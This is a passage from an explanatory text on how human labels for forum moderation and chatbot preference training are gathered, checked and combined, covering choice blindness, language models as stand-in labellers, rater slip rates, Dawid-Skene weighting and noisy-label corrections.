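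Asking people which of two replies is better suits chatbots, because people can compare replies without agreeing on what counts as acceptable. But the answer doesn't show whether both replies were fine or both were bad. On the forum, a labeller could say which of two insults was worse, but that wouldn't determine whether the system should block either one.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, measured how often more than one reply is acceptable. They gave 20 Malaysian participants prompts about local matters such as religion, language and work, each with three chatbot replies. Three people judged each reply as acceptable or not, and each person could accept all three replies or none. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two of the three people accepted two or more of the replies. The replies in one position had majority support on 73 prompts but were the single winner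 on only 14, so a forced choice would have hidden most of that support.

Chua and colleagues take the result as a sign that several culturally grounded answers can be valid at once. The 79% figure alone is weak evidence for this, because participants accepted 65% of all replies. If each person had accepted each reply at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more replies with majority support. The written reasons are better evidence, since some participants defended a losing reply on recognisable local or practical grounds. The sample was also small, and replies tied for first place on 44 prompts, so the count of winners depends partly on how the researchers broke ties. Still, the result does show that people often find several replies acceptable, which a forced-choice question can't record.

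### Showing the verdict or hiding it

A system has to show people its verdict before they can confirm or correct it. The author of a blocked post then has a reason to respond, and a moderator may be more willing to check a proposed verdict than to judge a post from scratch. But people may also accept whatever verdict they see.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in an experiment with 410 paid workers. The workers assigned themes, such as the influence of family on the decision to get vaccinated, to excerpts from community conversations, and five people judged each excerpt. Among workers who saw no suggestions, a majority chose 40% of the themes that the language model GPT-4 had picked. Among those who saw GPT-4's picks, a majority chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen presented them. All five people agreed on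 8% of the model's picks without suggestions, and on 38% when the interface highlighted those picks in advance.

The workers who saw suggestions weren't faster, but they felt more confident. They failed simple comprehension checks no more often than the others, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the result. Some may have found the suggestions helpful, especially since several themes could fit an excerpt. But the effect makes assisted labels a poor test of the model. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the assisted labels, its score on a measure that combines precision and recall rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers hadn't changed.

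The same problem could arise on the forum. The classifier described earlier blocked 572 posts, of which 447 were violations. If reviewers confirmed all the correct verdicts and 60% of the wrong ones, they would confirm 522 verdicts, and precision would appear to be 91% when it was really 78%. Developers can avoid this by recording whether each labeller had seen the verdict and testing the system only on labels from people who hadn't. They can also ask labellers for their own judgement first and then show them the verdict, so they can still object to it.

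People may even accept a judgement that they never made, which psychologists call choice blindness. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested for it in the kind of task that chatbot developers use. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of chatbot replies, chose the better reply in each pair and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page asking for an explanation presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went unnoticed or at least unmentioned. Of the 50 participants, 39 objected to none of the swaps.

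The conditions made the swaps easy to miss. The page showed only one reply, participants had no personal stake, and many probably had weak preferences. They agreed with the existing labels for the pairs only 56% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%. A forum member who had reported a threat against herself would surely notice if the site told her she had approved it. Wu also didn't test whether people accept a system's verdict, so the 91% isn't an estimate of how many wrong verdicts people would confirm.

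The result is still a good reason to distrust a screen that reads "You reported this post as abuse. Is that right?" and offers a single button. The person may click it without checking. To find out whether someone stands by a judgement, a developer should show the post again without the earlier answer and ask the original question.

False confirmations can also be hard to detect later. Wu trained reward models on a set of preferences with 10% of the labels swapped, and the smaller of two model designs lost only 0.9 percentage points of accuracy at predicting which reply people preferred. But when Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in score, the models learned almost nothing useful. Swapping the 30% with the largest difference did much less harm. People are plausibly most likely to accept a wrong judgement on close cases, which is where mistakes do the most damage.

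### Recording reasons

Asking people for reasons can help expose some of these mistakes. On 34.5% of Wu's swapped pairs, people didn't object to the swap but gave reasons that matched the reply they had originally chosen. A developer could have caught many of these by comparing the reasons with the text. On another 21%, the reasons matched the substituted reply, which suggests that people can sincerely explain choices they never made. On 35.5%, the reasons were too vague to match either reply.

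The reason a forum member gives for flagging a post can show which rule they had in mind, or that they misunderstood a joke. According to Ofcom, platforms typically ask for a broad category of harm, then sometimes a narrower one, and may add a box for comments. Categories are easy to count, but users with unusual complaints have to pick the nearest option. Comments capture more detail, but somebody has to read them.

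The available evidence suggests that starting a report is a greater obstacle than answering extra questions. In an Ofcom survey, fewer than 1% of users said that they hadn't reported content because they couldn't complete the process. That figure might not include people who never started because they expected a long form, so extra questions could still discourage reporting. A sensible compromise is to record the flag after one click and then ask for an optional reason.

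### Language models as stand-ins for users

A language model can label every post on a forum without fatigue and for far less than it would cost to ask people. Its labels could replace users' labels if they matched the target population's judgement closely enough, or if the errors were harmless, but Yue and Vance's study found large and systematic differences between model and human labels.

The study covered 1.25 million news comments and counted a comment as toxic when at least half of its crowd raters did. The crowd labeled 7.6% of comments toxic. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 labeled 22% toxic, and its Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled 27% of a smaller sample toxic. On that smaller sample, Haiku flagged 65% of the comments that the crowd considered toxic and about 19% of the rest. At those rates, it would flag about 2,200 of the example forum's 10,000 posts, including 455 of the 700 violations.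 That is more violations than the forum's readers flag, but only about a fifth of the model's flags would be correct.

Many of these false alarms came from the word "you". Haiku flagged 12% of non-toxic comments that didn't contain it and 51% of those that contained it or a related word at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". When Yue and Vance rewrote "you" in the third person in non-toxic replies deep in a conversation, the share that Haiku flagged fell from 28.4% to 19.5%.

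People address each other more as a conversation goes on, so the model's errors fell mostly on replies. With each further level of reply, toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 points according to Haiku's. Showing Haiku the comment being answered made this false rise larger. A forum that trained its classifier on such labels would tend to block members for addressing one another. All seven language models that Yue and Vance tested flagged non-toxic comments with many instances of "you" too often, even when they flagged only as many comments overall as the crowd did.

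The models might be detecting rudeness that the crowd missed. Some of the disputed comments support this, such as "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child", which no rater called toxic. Many moderators would agree with Haiku there, since an insult to another member is often worse than an insult to someone absent. But missed rudeness can't explain the reaction to the recommended article. Also, among comments that no rater had marked as toxic or insulting in any way, Haiku's false alarms rose from 8% to 43% as the number of such words increased. The crowd raters weren't necessarily readers of the news sites, so the study doesn't show how much the models would differ from an actual community.

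A model can have this problem even if its overall agreement score is good. In one comparison, Haiku agreed with the crowd better than Google's Gemma 3 did, but Haiku's labels showed toxicity rising with each reply, while Gemma's and the crowd's showed it falling. Developers need to compare a model's errors across different kinds of posts, such as replies and opening posts, before they rely on its labels.

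Models can also abandon their judgements easily. Wu told fifteen language models that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false claim, but the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. When Wu instead said the other reply was much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model switched 91% of the time. The fifteen included GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3, which newer models have replaced, so these rates may no longer hold.

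A model can still save work by choosing which posts people label. Yue and Vance propose a method in which the model predicts every label and helps select comments for human raters, and each comment has a known chance of selection. The human labels then correct the predictions, much as the forum's labellers counted each violation in their one-in-ten sample ten times. In simulated tests, a thousand human labels were enough to reject Haiku's false finding that toxicity rises with each reply.

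## Telling mistakes from real disagreement

When two forum members label the same post differently, the labels alone don't show whether one of them made a mistake or they hold different norms. To find out, the developer needs more evidence, such as a second label from the same person or that person's reason for the first.

### Five reasons two labels differ

*A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) divides disagreements about toxic comments into reducible ones, which shrink when labellers get more context, expertise or time, and irreducible ones, which remain. It helps a forum to separate five causes of disagreement, because each needs a different test.

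| Cause | Example | Test | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | A labeller presses the wrong button | Ask the same person again later, without showing the first answer | Correct the label, or collect more labels |
| Missing context | A labeller doesn't know that two members are old friends | Show the whole conversation and ask again | Show it to every labeller from the start |
| Ambiguous post | "Nice work, genius" may be praise or sarcasm | Ask each labeller what the post means | Let labellers answer "unclear" or record both readings |
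| Different threshold | Both labellers find a joke unkind, but only one thinks it unkind enough to be abuse | Ask how severe it is, and compare how often each labeller sees a violation | Set the line where the target population would |
| Different value | One labeller objects to mocking religion, the other to swearing | Look for subjects on which each is the stricter one, and ask for reasons | Keep both labels and decide whose judgement counts |

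Missing context is worth ruling out early because it is easy to fix. Yue and Vance's results suggest that showing labellers the comment that a reply responds to can prevent many "toxic" labels. Labellers can also change their minds. Zhang and colleagues point out that people's beliefs develop, so if someone answers differently a year later, the first answer wasn't necessarily a mistake.

### The repeat-label test

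Slips are the easiest cause to measure. Suppose each labeller has one stable answer for each post but gives the opposite answer by mistake with probability e. If they judge the same post twice, their answers match when neither is a slip or when both are. The share of matching answers is therefore

R = (1 − e)² + e²

which gives

e = (1 − √(2R − 1)) / 2

A labeller who repeats the same answer 90% of the time therefore slips on about 5.3% of posts.

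Two people with identical norms and this slip rate would also agree on 90% of posts, since it makes no difference whether one person or two gave the answers. If their stable answers to a post differ, their labels match only when exactly one of them slips, which happens 10% of the time. Let d be the share of posts on which their stable answers differ. Their labels then agree on a share

A = (1 − d)R + d(1 − R)

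of posts, so

d = (R − A) / (2R − 1)

If they agree on only 70% of posts, d = 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. Their labels conflict on the other 30%. A stable difference explains the conflict on 22.5% of all posts, and a mistake by one of them explains it on the remaining 7.5%, where they would otherwise agree.

The calculation estimates how many conflicts are slips, but not which ones. It also counts every stable difference as disagreement, even when it comes from a mistake. For example, a labeller who doesn't know that two members are friends will probably give the same wrong answer twice.

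*What Majority Labels Hide* provides real figures for this calculation. Nine recruits labelled 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic as sexist or not, with three native speakers judging each comment. When 96 comments reappeared in later batches, labellers repeated their first answer 93.4% of the time on average, which implies a slip rate of about 3.4%. At that rate, three people with identical judgement would be unanimous on about 90% of comments, but the actual figure was 65.9%. If slips were independent, the three labellers would consistently disagree on about 28% of comments. Slips alone would explain only about 7 percentage points of the 34% of comments that were disputed. The estimate of 28% could easily be off by three points either way, because the 96 comments produced only 288 repeat judgements.

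The algebra assumes that slips are independent and equally likely on every post. They are not independent if labellers remember their first answers. Suppose labellers really slip on 10% of posts, so that 82% of their repeated answers would match, but memory raises the match rate to 90%. The developer would estimate a stable difference of 25% when the true figure was 19%. Waiting several weeks before repeating the questions reduces this problem, but it also gives people time to change their minds.

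Slips are also more common on borderline posts. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) analysed about 100,000 repeat labels from a large collection of online comments. On comments where 55–60% of labels were "toxic", people reversed their own answer 29% of the time. This implies a slip rate of 17.6%, compared with an average of 12.2% across the collection. Many of these reversals probably came from indecision rather than carelessness. Developers can allow for this by grouping posts according to how evenly their labels split and estimating a slip rate for each group, as Gordon and colleagues did.

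Labellers sometimes change their answers in a pattern that no slip rate can capture. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the function of each, then repeat the work months later. The expert divided the texts in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. The new labels came in much the same order as the old ones but were shifted by one step, which independent slips would be unlikely to produce. One reader of three myths is little evidence about forums, but a labeller who becomes steadily stricter would also break the assumption that slips are independent.

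Labellers can also become more consistent with practice. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores agreed poorly. When two of them scored some of the texts again, their new scores correlated at 0.678, more strongly than either person's new scores correlated with their own first ones. They had apparently come to use the scale similarly, so part of their original disagreement wasn't stable. However, the researchers had chosen some of the texts because the first scores were far apart, and extreme differences tend to shrink on a second measurement anyway.

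### Separating thresholds from values

Two labellers with the same values would rank posts in the same order of severity, even if one had a lower threshold for calling a post abuse. Suppose Ana labels 300 of 1,000 posts as abuse and Ben labels 200. If Ana is simply stricter, her 300 posts include all of Ben's 200. But if Ana accepts 80 of Ben's 200, changing either person's threshold won't reconcile their labels. Random slips would also produce some of these cases, about 43 if each person mislabels 5% of posts. The developer should therefore check whether there are more such cases than slips would explain, and whether they share a subject, such as religion.

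A quick first check is to compare how often each labeller sees a violation. In the Arabic study, one of the Moroccan labellers called 33% of comments sexist and another called 55% of the same comments sexist, so they must have disagreed on at least 22% of them. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers had hidden 450 clear-cut comments among the others and every labeller got at least 95% of these right. But clear cases don't show how people judge borderline ones, so labellers can pass such a check and still have very different thresholds.

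A large gap can also mean that someone has misunderstood the task. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that exact agreement between labellers fell from 62% to 39% after a new labeller joined. The newcomer saw stigma in 66.7% of items, while the two returning labellers saw it in 30.0% and 24.7%. The newcomer may have had a lower threshold, or may not have learned what the others meant by stigma. The developer could discuss a few examples with the newcomer and then ask for fresh labels on other items. If the newcomer can explain the definition correctly but the gap remains, a real difference in judgement is more likely.

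Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, looked for misreading in HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 posts. Three crowd workers had labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal and highlighted words to justify their choices. The researchers took posts on which the workers had split between "hate speech" and "offensive" and measured how much each pair's highlights overlapped, dividing the number of words that both people had highlighted by the number that either had.

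The average overlap in highlighted words was 0.586 for pairs who chose different labels and 0.568 for pairs who chose the same one, a difference well within chance (p = 0.770). If misreading had caused the disagreements, the overlap should have been lower for pairs who disagreed. Some of those pairs had highlighted exactly the same words. This suggests that people noticed the same insult but judged its severity differently.

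But the highlights don't show how people understood the words. Two workers may highlight the same slur while one reads it as an attack and the other as a greeting between friends. Someone can also highlight the right words and then press the wrong button. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three labels per post aren't enough to separate thresholds from noise, and asking the same workers again would have helped.

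They also emphasise that 42.6% of the disputed posts in their test set were split only between hate speech and offensiveness. For the other 57.4%, at least one worker had called the post normal, so people often disagreed about whether anything was wrong with it. A forum that removes both hate speech and offensive posts doesn't need to settle disputes between those two labels.

### Asking labellers to review their disputes

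Another way to find the causes of disagreement is to bring the labellers together to go through their conflicting answers. Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) did this in *ToxiREX* with comments from Reddit threads about major news events. Three people first read each comment in its conversation, wrote down its main toxic implication, and answered detailed questions about whom the implication concerned and what it claimed about them. They then reviewed their answers for 47 English comments that all three agreed had such an implication, while looking at each other's answers.

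One question asked what kind of claim the comment made, such as a claim about someone's behaviour or character. The three had given identical answers on 38% of the comments. They attributed the conflict to an error on 11%, and on 23% they decided that the different answers were all correct. On 15% they had interpreted the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid. They couldn't fully explain or reconcile the difference on the remaining 13%. The share of comments with conflicts attributed to error ranged from 2% to 21%, depending on the question.

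Labellers sometimes disagreed even though all their answers were correct, because of how the question was set up. One comment asked whether God had sent an earthquake to punish Turkey for becoming less secular. One labeller recorded harm to Turkish Muslims, while the others recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan or his government. The comment mentions both, but the labellers had to choose one main implication. Letting them record several implications would have removed the conflict.

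These percentages don't measure how often people make mistakes in judging whether a post is a violation, because the review covered only comments that everyone already considered toxic. The labellers also assessed their own disputes, and they may have been reluctant to admit an error or reject a colleague's reading. A forum could reduce this reluctance by having each labeller privately review the others' reasons with the names removed.

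### What disagreement does to test scores

Developers usually test a classifier against the majority's label for each post. If two of three labellers call a post abuse and the classifier blocks it, the decision counts as correct, although one person in three would object. Gordon and colleagues proposed the disagreement deconvolution, a test that measures how well a classifier's verdicts match individuals' stable judgements.

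The method first estimates the slip rate e from repeat labels, as above. If a share p of a comment's labels are "toxic", that share includes people who find the comment toxic and didn't slip, along with people who find it acceptable and did. Removing the expected slips gives the share who stably find it toxic:

p* = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

If the slip rate is 5.3% and 30% of labels call a comment toxic, the corrected share is about 28%. If the original share is below the slip rate, the method treats the few "toxic" labels as mistakes and sets the corrected share to zero. It then draws ten or more simulated labels for each comment using the corrected share and scores the classifier's verdict against each one.

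Gordon and colleagues tested this on 1.8 million online comments using ROC AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen toxic comment higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The paper's summary describes a fall from 0.95 to 0.73, but those figures are for different classifiers. The best published model had scored 0.95 against majority labels. The 0.73 is for a hypothetical classifier that always gives the majority's verdict, and so would score 1 against majority labels. When Gordon and colleagues trained a real model, it scored 0.973 against majority labels and 0.726 against individuals' estimated stable judgements.

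The imaginary classifier's recall was only 49%, so about half of the stable "toxic" judgements were about comments that most people found acceptable. Predicting the majority view more accurately could not satisfy the people who made those judgements.

Gordon and colleagues present the imaginary classifier's results as the best that any classifier could achieve. This is true for accuracy, because the majority's answer matches the most people's labels on each comment, but not for ROC AUC, which depends on how the classifier ranks comments. The imaginary classifier gives each comment one of only two scores, so it can't distinguish a comment that 10% of people object to from one that 45% do. A classifier that ranked comments by the share of people who object could achieve a ROC AUC above 0.73.

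The correction makes much less difference where people mostly agree. Always following the majority was 99.7% accurate at identifying which sense of a word a sentence used and 91.1% accurate at naming the object in a picture, but only 62.6% accurate at judging whether news articles were credible. The results also depend heavily on the estimated slip rate. When Gordon and colleagues ignored the repeat labels and inferred slips from patterns across labellers, the toxicity score rose from 0.73 to 0.81. For a set of web pages rated for adult content, the two methods gave slip rates of 23% and 5%.

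The researchers tested the method on 2,662 cases in which someone had judged the same comment at least three times, and took each person's most frequent answer as their stable one. The method estimated a slip rate of 11.2%, close to the observed 10.1%. However, the correction closed only about a third of the gap between the ROC AUC computed from single labels and the one computed from people's most frequent answers. The method is therefore better at showing that ordinary scores are too high than at providing exact scores to replace them.

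*How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023) describes a related measure, the number of people whose labels it would take to match a classifier's score. Recent studies that separate disputed items from unanimous ones also find that classifiers make more errors on the disputed items. Muhumuza and colleagues' standard classifier matched the majority on 80% of unanimous posts but 58% of disputed ones, a gap hidden by its overall accuracy of 69%. In the Arabic study, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and two smaller models trained on the labels were wrong on 30–45% of disputed comments and 9–23% of unanimous ones.

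Disputed comments may also be harder to understand, so disagreement may not explain the whole difference. But when three people split two to one, one of them picked at random will contradict the majority a third of the time, and the models contradicted it about as often. Some of the models' errors were also defensible. The Arabic errors that the researchers examined by hand included 19 derogatory generalisations about women that the majority had labelled "not sexist". For 14 of these, one of the three labellers had agreed with the model that the comment was sexist.

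### When to treat disagreement as error

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) argues that some disagreement can be treated as noise because it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes by participants and researchers. Developers can resolve it by correcting the mistakes or improving the task. This works when a question has an answer that labellers would accept once they saw the evidence, such as whether "you" refers to another member or to people in general. It also suits a system built to enforce a written policy, because the people who wrote the policy can say what they meant. If labellers only guessed what a vague rule covers, keeping all their guesses doesn't respect anyone's values.

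Guidelines and expertise are less effective when people disagree about the norm itself. Gordon and colleagues cite one study in which giving labellers a definition of hate speech did little to improve their agreement, and another in which the moderators of a popular Reddit community disagreed on 29% of removed posts. The survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022) reports low agreement among both experts and amateurs in one hate speech dataset. It also mentions a case in which a more general guideline produced more agreement about toxicity, so adding detail doesn't always help.

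Higher agreement can also be misleading. Suppose a trainer tells labellers that rough teasing is never abuse. They may then agree on 95% of posts, but they have learned the trainer's norm, and their labels no longer reflect the views of people who object to teasing. To check for this, a developer can ask other members of the target population to judge the same posts with full context but without the training. If training has removed mistakes, the new labels should match these members' judgements better than the labels made before training did. If the labellers agree with each other more but match the members less, the training has replaced the population's norm with the trainer's.

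Removing disputed posts from the data is a poor alternative. It can raise test scores, as Gordon and colleagues note, but users will keep writing such posts and the system will still have to judge them. Removing labellers because they often disagree, or using statistical methods to give them less weight, carries a similar risk. The Arabic study's researchers had a better reason when they tightened their recruitment after a pilot round. The people whose labels differed sharply from the others' included someone of a different nationality and someone who had been born and lived outside the region. These two didn't belong to the population whose judgement the researchers wanted.

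## Combining labels by vote and by estimated reliability

A forum with several labels for one post usually needs a single verdict, either to act on or to train its classifier. The simplest rule is a majority vote. Other methods give some labellers more weight, or correct the result for mistakes that users are known to make. All of these methods were designed to remove errors, but they can also remove genuine disagreement.

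### What a majority vote removes

Suppose nine people label a post independently, and each has a 70% chance of giving the right answer. The majority is right when at least five of them are, and the probability of that is

Σ (k = 5 to 9) C(9, k) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.90

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to choose k people from nine. Three such labellers would produce a correct majority 78% of the time, and 25 would do so 98% of the time. This is Condorcet's jury theorem, and it depends on two conditions. Each labeller must be right more often than wrong. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine would be right just 27% of the time. The labellers' mistakes must also be independent. If none of the nine can see the comment that a post answers, they may all misread it in the same way, and more votes won't help.

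Suppose instead that nobody makes mistakes, but 70% of the community considers the post a violation and 30% doesn't. By the same arithmetic, the vote of a random panel of nine matches the larger group's view 90% of the time. The smaller group's view wins on 22% of panels of three but only 2% of panels of 25. Adding labellers, the usual remedy for noise, therefore makes the result less likely to reflect the minority's view. A seven-to-two vote could come from mistakes or from real disagreement, so a developer needs the repeat labels and reasons described in the previous section to tell which.

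The loss is greater for some kinds of post than others. In HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found disagreement on 67.9% of offensive posts but only 35.5% of normal ones. Offensive posts lie between normal ones and hate speech, so labellers who disagree with the majority can rate them as either milder or more severe.

Developers can avoid some of this loss by training on the share of people who chose each label. In *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, Kohli (2026) compared this approach with training on majority labels, using 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Models trained on the shares predicted the most popular answer about as often as models trained on majority labels (77.8% and 76.9%), but their uncertainty correlated more strongly with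 people's disagreement (0.64, up from 0.49). Adding the same amount of uncertainty to every training label, which requires no extra labels, didn't raise the correlation.

Estimating shares takes more labels than most forums collect. In Kohli's experiment, ten people per pair gave most of the improvement in predicted shares, but identifying the contentious pairs took 20 to 50. The numbers may differ for labels of abuse. A forum still has to decide what share of people must object before it removes a post.

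### Weighting labellers by their estimated error rates

A majority vote gives a careless labeller as much influence as a careful one. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates even when nobody knows the right answers. They developed the method for medical records, and dataset builders now use it widely. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of videos labelled for boredom, confusion and similar states, used a procedure that works as follows when applied to a forum:

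1. Guess the true label of each post, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as correct, and calculate how often each labeller misses a violation and how often they see one that isn't there.
3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to people with lower error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle or a set number of rounds has passed.

For the third step, let aᵢ be the probability that labeller i says "violation" when a post is one, and bᵢ the probability that they say it when the post is acceptable. Let π be the share of all posts that are violations. The estimated probability p that a post is a violation is then given by

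ln(p / (1 − p)) = ln(π / (1 − π)) + Σ ln(aᵢ / bᵢ) + Σ ln((1 − aᵢ) / (1 − bᵢ))

The first sum covers the labellers who said "violation" and the second covers those who said "acceptable".

If a labeller is right with probability q on both kinds of post, their vote has a weight of ln(q / (1 − q)). A labeller who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20. One who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, and five of them voting together have a combined weight of 2.03. A 90% labeller therefore narrowly outweighs five 60% labellers who all disagree with them. Suppose the 90% labeller calls a post a violation and the other five say it isn't. If half of all posts were violations, p would be 54%. On the example forum, where only 7% of posts are violations, the same votes would make p about 8%, and the post would stay up.

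This weighting works well in simulations where every item has a right answer. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve labellers, two of whom were adversarial and wrong more often than right. With five labels per item, majority vote recovered 87.3% of the true labels and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 94.4%. The method's advantage shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points when mediocre labellers replaced the two adversarial ones. It grew to 8.7–10.8 points when labellers made more errors on one of the two categories, because the method estimates a separate error rate for each category.

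*STABLEVAL* (2026) simulated people scoring AI systems, with up to 40% of the labellers adversarial. Majority vote deteriorated sharply, while Dawid and Skene's method had the lowest error. However, every method tested still ranked the systems correctly more than 98.8% of the time, so the choice of method affected the scores much more than the ranking. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) proves that Dawid and Skene's method has an exponentially small error rate when its assumptions hold.

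One of those assumptions is that each item has a true label, which simulated items have by design. *STABLEVAL* also simulated strict and lenient labellers, and Dawid and Skene's method handled them better than majority vote did. In that simulation strictness was a kind of error, but on a forum a strict labeller may be applying a different norm.

### How consistent dissent comes to look like error

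Suppose five members label the same 100 posts without slips. Three regulars see abuse in the same 10 posts. Two newcomers see abuse in those 10 and also in 20 posts of rough teasing. Majority vote marks 10 posts as violations, so step 2 gives the regulars a perfect record and the newcomers a false alarm rate of 20 out of 90, or 22%. Repeating the steps changes neither the labels nor these error rates.

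That record then reduces the weight of the newcomers' later abuse labels. Suppose two newcomers label another teasing post as abuse and one regular labels it acceptable. Majority vote would class it as abuse. But suppose the method estimates that everyone catches 99% of violations, and that the false alarm rate is 1% for regulars and 22% for newcomers. If a tenth of posts are violations, the formula gives a probability of abuse of about 2%, so the method would class the post as acceptable.

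Munir and colleagues call this the "noisy sensor" fallacy, which is to treat labellers as faulty instruments, so that a statistical model wrongly counts differing views as error. I would add that the method doesn't necessarily favour the majority. If it started from the newcomers' labels in this example, it would settle on 30 violations and estimate that the regulars miss two-thirds of them. That solution fits the 500 labels better by the method's own measure, the probability of seeing those labels if the estimates were right. The developer's starting guess therefore determines which group appears unreliable, and nobody can tell from the labels whether teasing is abuse.

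Some developers remove the labellers with the lowest scores entirely. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using two datasets in which other checks had already identified the spammers. In one, 123 people, 19 of them spammers, had rated 350 items for safety. The other was a survey of 207 crowd workers, 40 of them spammers. The researchers compared MACE, a relative of Dawid and Skene's method that estimates how likely each person is to be answering properly, with two scores based on agreement between labellers.

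None of the three methods classified the survey's respondents as spammers or genuine better than removing nobody did. On the safety ratings, two of the methods helped slightly, and worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of people. Removing more than about 5% moved the average label away from the genuine labellers' average with every method. Only these two of the 22 datasets considered had the necessary records, so results may differ on other tasks.

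The filters failed partly because most spammers gave answers much like everyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer instead of clicking at random. A score based on agreement can reward repeating one answer. In the example, someone who clicked "acceptable" on all 100 posts without reading them would match the majority label on 90, while the newcomers would match it on only 80, so a filter would remove the newcomers first. Dawid and Skene's method handles this spammer better because it gives a weight of ln 1, which is zero, to the votes of anyone who is equally likely to say "violation" whether or not a post is one (aᵢ = bᵢ).

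### Correcting for known error rates

Most forum posts have only a flag or no flag, rather than labels from a panel. If the developer knows how often users miss violations and how often they flag acceptable posts, the developer can correct for both. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) shows how to do this for a classifier.

On the example forum, users miss 50% of violations and flag 3% of acceptable posts. If a share π of posts are violations, the expected share of posts with a flag is

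f = 0.5π + 0.03(1 − π) = 0.03 + 0.47π

The forum's users flag 629 of 10,000 posts, or 6.29%. Solving for π gives

π = (0.0629 − 0.03) / 0.47 = 0.07

which is the true rate of 7%.

The same equation applies to each post. If a post has a probability p of being a violation, it has a probability 0.03 + 0.47p of getting a flag. A classifier trained on raw flags learns this second probability, which is only 0.5 even for a certain violation. A forum that blocked only posts scoring above a threshold of 0.5 would therefore block nothing. The developer should lower the threshold to 0.265, because a post with that probability of getting a flag has a probability of 0.5 of being a violation.

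Natarajan and colleagues also showed two ways to make the correction during training. The first gives flagged posts a weight of 0.735 and unflagged posts a weight of 0.265, so a mistake on a flagged post counts about 2.8 times as much. Unflagged posts get less weight because they may well be violations that users missed. The second adjusts the penalty for each wrong prediction so that the errors in the labels cancel out on average. The same idea can be used to count violations. Each flagged post counts as 2.06 violations (0.97 / 0.47) and each unflagged post as −0.06 (−0.03 / 0.47). These values don't make sense for a single post, but they add up to 700 over all 10,000 posts.

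In one of the paper's tests on artificial data, the corrected methods were more than 88% accurate even with 40% of the labels corrupted. But the researchers corrupted those labels at random, and real flags pose two further problems.

The first is finding the error rates. If 50% of violations are missed, a false flag rate of 1% would imply that 10.8% of the forum's posts are violations, while a rate of 5% would imply only 2.9%. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), most existing corrections need developers to know the rates or estimate them from clean or repeated labels. That paper proposes a method that does not need the rates, but *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) concludes that there is no general way to learn the best classifier without knowing them. A forum can estimate the error rates from a labelled sample like the one described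 earlier.

The second problem is that the rates vary from post to post, while the correction assumes that users are equally likely to miss every violation. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) studies the more general case, where the chance of a wrong label depends on the item. Suppose half of the forum's violations are open threats, which users flag 80% of the time, and half are coded insults, which they flag 20% of the time. The average is still 50%, so the corrected total is still 700. But the 20% rate for coded insults is below the threshold of 0.265, so a classifier that learned the flagging rates perfectly would leave every coded insult up, and the people those insults target would be worse off than the accurate total suggests.

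To measure the error rates, someone also has to decide which flags are false. If regulars check the sample, they count the newcomers' flags on teasing as part of the 3%, and the correction then removes those flags as noise.

### What pooled comparisons select

Scores fitted to many people's comparisons of chatbot replies rank the replies by Borda count, as described earlier. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the training data, such as who answered or which instructions they had.

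In the earlier example, where 55 people rank three replies A, B, C and 45 rank them B, C, A, the fitted scores put B first although a majority prefers A. With two points for a first place and one for a second, B wins by 145 to 110. A developer would therefore be wrong to say that the trained chatbot follows the majority's preference.

The Borda count can produce bad results for a small group that has a lot at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and prefer replies that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for their studies. Suppose mentioning the grant benefits each low-income user by 10 points and annoys every other user by 1 point, and that 20% of users are low-income. Mentioning it would benefit users by 1.2 points on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), but 80% of comparisons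 would favour leaving it out.

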